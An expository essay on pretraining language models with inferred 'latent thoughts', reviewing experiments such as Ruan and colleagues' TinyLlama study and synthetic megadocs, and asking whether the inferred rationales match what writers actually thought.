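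For example, let X be the total of £51 in the restaurant letter, and suppose only two thoughts could lead to it. The model assigns probability 1/8 to the man adding without carrying, which always leads to 51. It assigns 7/8 to him making up a total below the real one, which leads to 51 one time in seven. Each thought contributes 1/8, so the probability of 51 is 1/4, and its base-2 logarithm is −2. If q gives the two thoughts equal weight, the bound is also −2. If q puts all its weight on the first thought, the bound falls to −3.

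The bound is exact when q matches the model's posterior over the thoughts, and the formula does not include what the man actually thought. In this example, the best q divides its weight equally, even if he forgot to carry.

### Training on inferred thoughts

In their first experiment, Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the thoughts. They gave it a chunk of text and what preceded it, and asked for missing background knowledge and the reasoning behind each claim. They then continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 480 million tokens of mathematical web text with these thoughts added. Each model in the comparison trained on 8 billion tokens in total, with material repeated where necessary.

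The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 480 million tokens alone, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of different web text | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original text with latent thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |
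| Latent thoughts mixed with unrelated chunks | 22.4% | 20.2% |

Adding thoughts therefore helped more than adding much more real text. In the last row, the thoughts no longer matched the text around them. On MATH, the model still kept most of its advantage over the one trained on 8 billion tokens of different text, but on GSM8K it kept only about a third. This version also removed the markers that separate thoughts from text, so the mismatch may not explain all of the loss.

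GPT-4o-mini is far more capable than TinyLlama, and its knowledge could account for much of the gain. Ruan and colleagues therefore tried having the model improve its own thoughts. They first trained it on 240 million tokens of text with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini, and then repeated the following cycle on 1.92 billion tokens of other text:

1. The current model reads a chunk and writes four thoughts that might lie behind it.
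2. Each thought gets the weight p(Z, X) / q(Z | X). The weight is high if the thought is plausible and makes the text likely, and lower if the model infers it very readily.
3. The procedure picks one of the four at random, in proportion to their weights.
4. The researchers train a new model on the text with the chosen thoughts. Placing a thought before its chunk teaches the model to use it for prediction, and placing it afterward teaches the model to infer thoughts from text.

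Accuracy on MATH rose over three rounds and exceeded that of a model trained for equally long on the raw text. Generating more candidate thoughts in step 1 also helped. On GSM8K, accuracy fell over successive rounds when the researchers tested the models with worked examples in the prompt, but stayed above that of models trained on raw text. The decline did not appear after the models had trained on such problems.

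A model can thus gain from thoughts it generated itself, after some initial help from a stronger model. But the cycle selects thoughts by the model's own probabilities and never compares them with a record of anyone's thinking.

### Thoughts in ordinary web text

Mathematics may be a favorable case, because a missing derivation is often what a reader needs. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tried latent thoughts on general web text in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, along with text generated by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much larger assistant model.

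They compared three kinds of added text. The first was 32 paraphrases of each document, shuffled among the paraphrases of other documents. The second was one long "megadoc" that joined the original and its 32 paraphrases. For the third, they split the document at 32 points and had Llama write a thought at each, explaining how the text that follows could be derived from the text before it.

| Added text | Data efficiency | Gain in accuracy on three benchmarks |
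| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate paraphrases | 1.48× | 5% |
| Joined paraphrases | 1.64× | 6% |
| Latent thoughts | 1.80× | 9% |

A data efficiency of 1.80 means a model trained only on real text would need an estimated 1.8 times as much text to reach the same loss. Kim and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary web text the models had not seen. They note that Ruan and colleagues had not found a lower loss on mathematical text, so their own result connects latent thoughts more directly with predicting what people write.

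The model trained on far more added thought than original text, roughly 424 tokens for every 38. The average document had 1,243 tokens and the average thought had 424. Yet the joined paraphrases, which don't reconstruct reasoning, provided much of the improvement. Both methods helped partly because the model could train for longer before it began to memorize the text.

Here too, the model that generated the thoughts was stronger than the one that learned from them. When Kim and colleagues made the learner five times as large, it gained more. If the gains came only from copying a stronger model, they should have shrunk as the difference in ability narrowed. Kim and colleagues take this as a reason to expect that the method would also work with thoughts from an equally capable model, but they did not test it.

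### Thinking before each token

Llama and GPT-4o-mini could see the words they were trying to explain. Other methods have the model think before it sees the next token, which is closer to its situation as a predictor. In *RLP* (2025), a network writes a short thought c at a point in an ordinary text and then predicts the token that follows. Its reward is

log p(next | text, c) − log p(next | text),

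which is the amount by which the thought raised the log probability of the real next token. A slowly changing copy of the network provides the second term by predicting without a thought. If the thought raises the token's probability from 1/8 to 1/2, the reward is two bits.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes a related method, in which a model makes several attempts to reason its way to each next token, brainstorming and correcting itself along the way. Both methods let the model take extra steps before a prediction it would otherwise make in a single pass.

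The *RLP* reward is no higher for the writer's reasoning than for any other reasoning that leads equally well to the same token. In the restaurant letter, a thought that adds the prices without carrying and one that subtracts £20 from the correct total earn the same reward if they raise the probability of 51 equally. More letters from the same man might not separate the two, because the network could learn when to subtract.

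### A useful rationale and the writer's own thoughts

A correct derivation can explain a text and teach a model something even if the writer never made it. So even if writers think before they write, and adding thoughts to their texts helps a model learn, the argument from compression doesn't show that the model has recovered what they were thinking. Whoever wrote the web page on statistics may have found the instruction to subtract the average in a textbook and copied it, or may have followed it for so long that the reason no longer came to mind. GPT-4o-mini's explanation would be just as useful to TinyLlama in either case.

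The prompt that Ruan and colleagues used asks GPT-4o-mini for the background and reasoning underlying each claim. A reader needs these to accept the claim, but the writer may have had none of them in mind. The researchers describe the model's thoughts as a proxy for human ones and observe that their form is clean and consistent. Real thinking also includes false starts, worries about the reader and sentences that the writer decides to leave out.

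Even perfect prediction of the text would not show which thoughts the writer had. One model might infer that most people who write 51 forgot to carry, and another that most made the number up. Both could still give 51 the same probability in every letter, and so have the same loss on the letters. Only information about the thoughts could show which model was right.

*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that helps with text that had no writer. The researchers observe that people usually know their goal before they choose their words, while a predictor gets the words first. They therefore copy a later part of each training text and insert it earlier as a stated goal.

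One of their tests is a puzzle in which several paths lead away from a starting point and only one reaches the target. A model with ordinary training chose the right path 50% of the time when there were two, 20% when there were five and 5% when there were 20, which is no better than guessing. The choice is hard to learn because, once the training text has revealed the first step, the model can get the rest right by following the path. With the inserted goals, the model solved all three versions perfectly, even when it wrote its answer in the ordinary way.

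A program generated these puzzles and their solutions. The inserted goals helped because they directed training toward the difficult choice, and the same could be true of some latent thoughts. This explanation fits Kempt and Lavie's argument that a model that imitates people thinking aloud really does reason, though in a fundamentally different way from people.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models often reach correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems with invalid written steps, and more often on harder problems. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning before it was sound. Similarly, a good prediction of a writer's next sentence is weak evidence that the thought the model wrote before it was the writer's.

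### A test with recorded drafts

Recordings of people as they write could separate useful thoughts from real ones. Suppose volunteers think aloud while writing short explanations, and software saves every draft. For each passage, researchers could prepare three rationales:

- the writer's own thoughts, taken from the recording
- a reconstruction by a model that has seen only the finished text
- an expert's sound argument for the same passage, by a route the writer didn't take

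The researchers would write all three kinds of rationale in the same plain style and at the same length, since hesitations and half-finished sentences could otherwise affect the result. They would then train identical models on the passages, giving each model one kind of rationale, and compare the models' loss on new texts.

If the expert's argument helps as much as the writer's own thoughts, the benefit comes from having a good reason for the passage, whoever thought of it. If the writer's thoughts help more, especially with other texts by the same person, they contain something that a good argument lacks. The difference should be largest where the writer made a mistake, because a sound argument can't have a false conclusion.

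This comparison would show which thoughts are useful. Researchers should test whether a model's reconstruction is accurate by using things that the finished text leaves out. For example, a writer might have drafted and then deleted a paragraph defending the opposite view. An accurate reconstruction of her thinking should make that paragraph more probable relative to one that someone else deleted from an essay on the same subject.

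A first attempt could use recordings like those of the chemistry students who talked as they worked through problems. But people don't say everything they think, and talking may change how they work.

Some thoughts also leave no trace in the text. If two people add 36 and 59 by different methods and both write only "95", no model can determine from the answer which method each used. It can at best assign each method the right probability. If a model assigns a 70% probability to carrying the one, researchers with enough recordings could check whether about 70% of such writers did.
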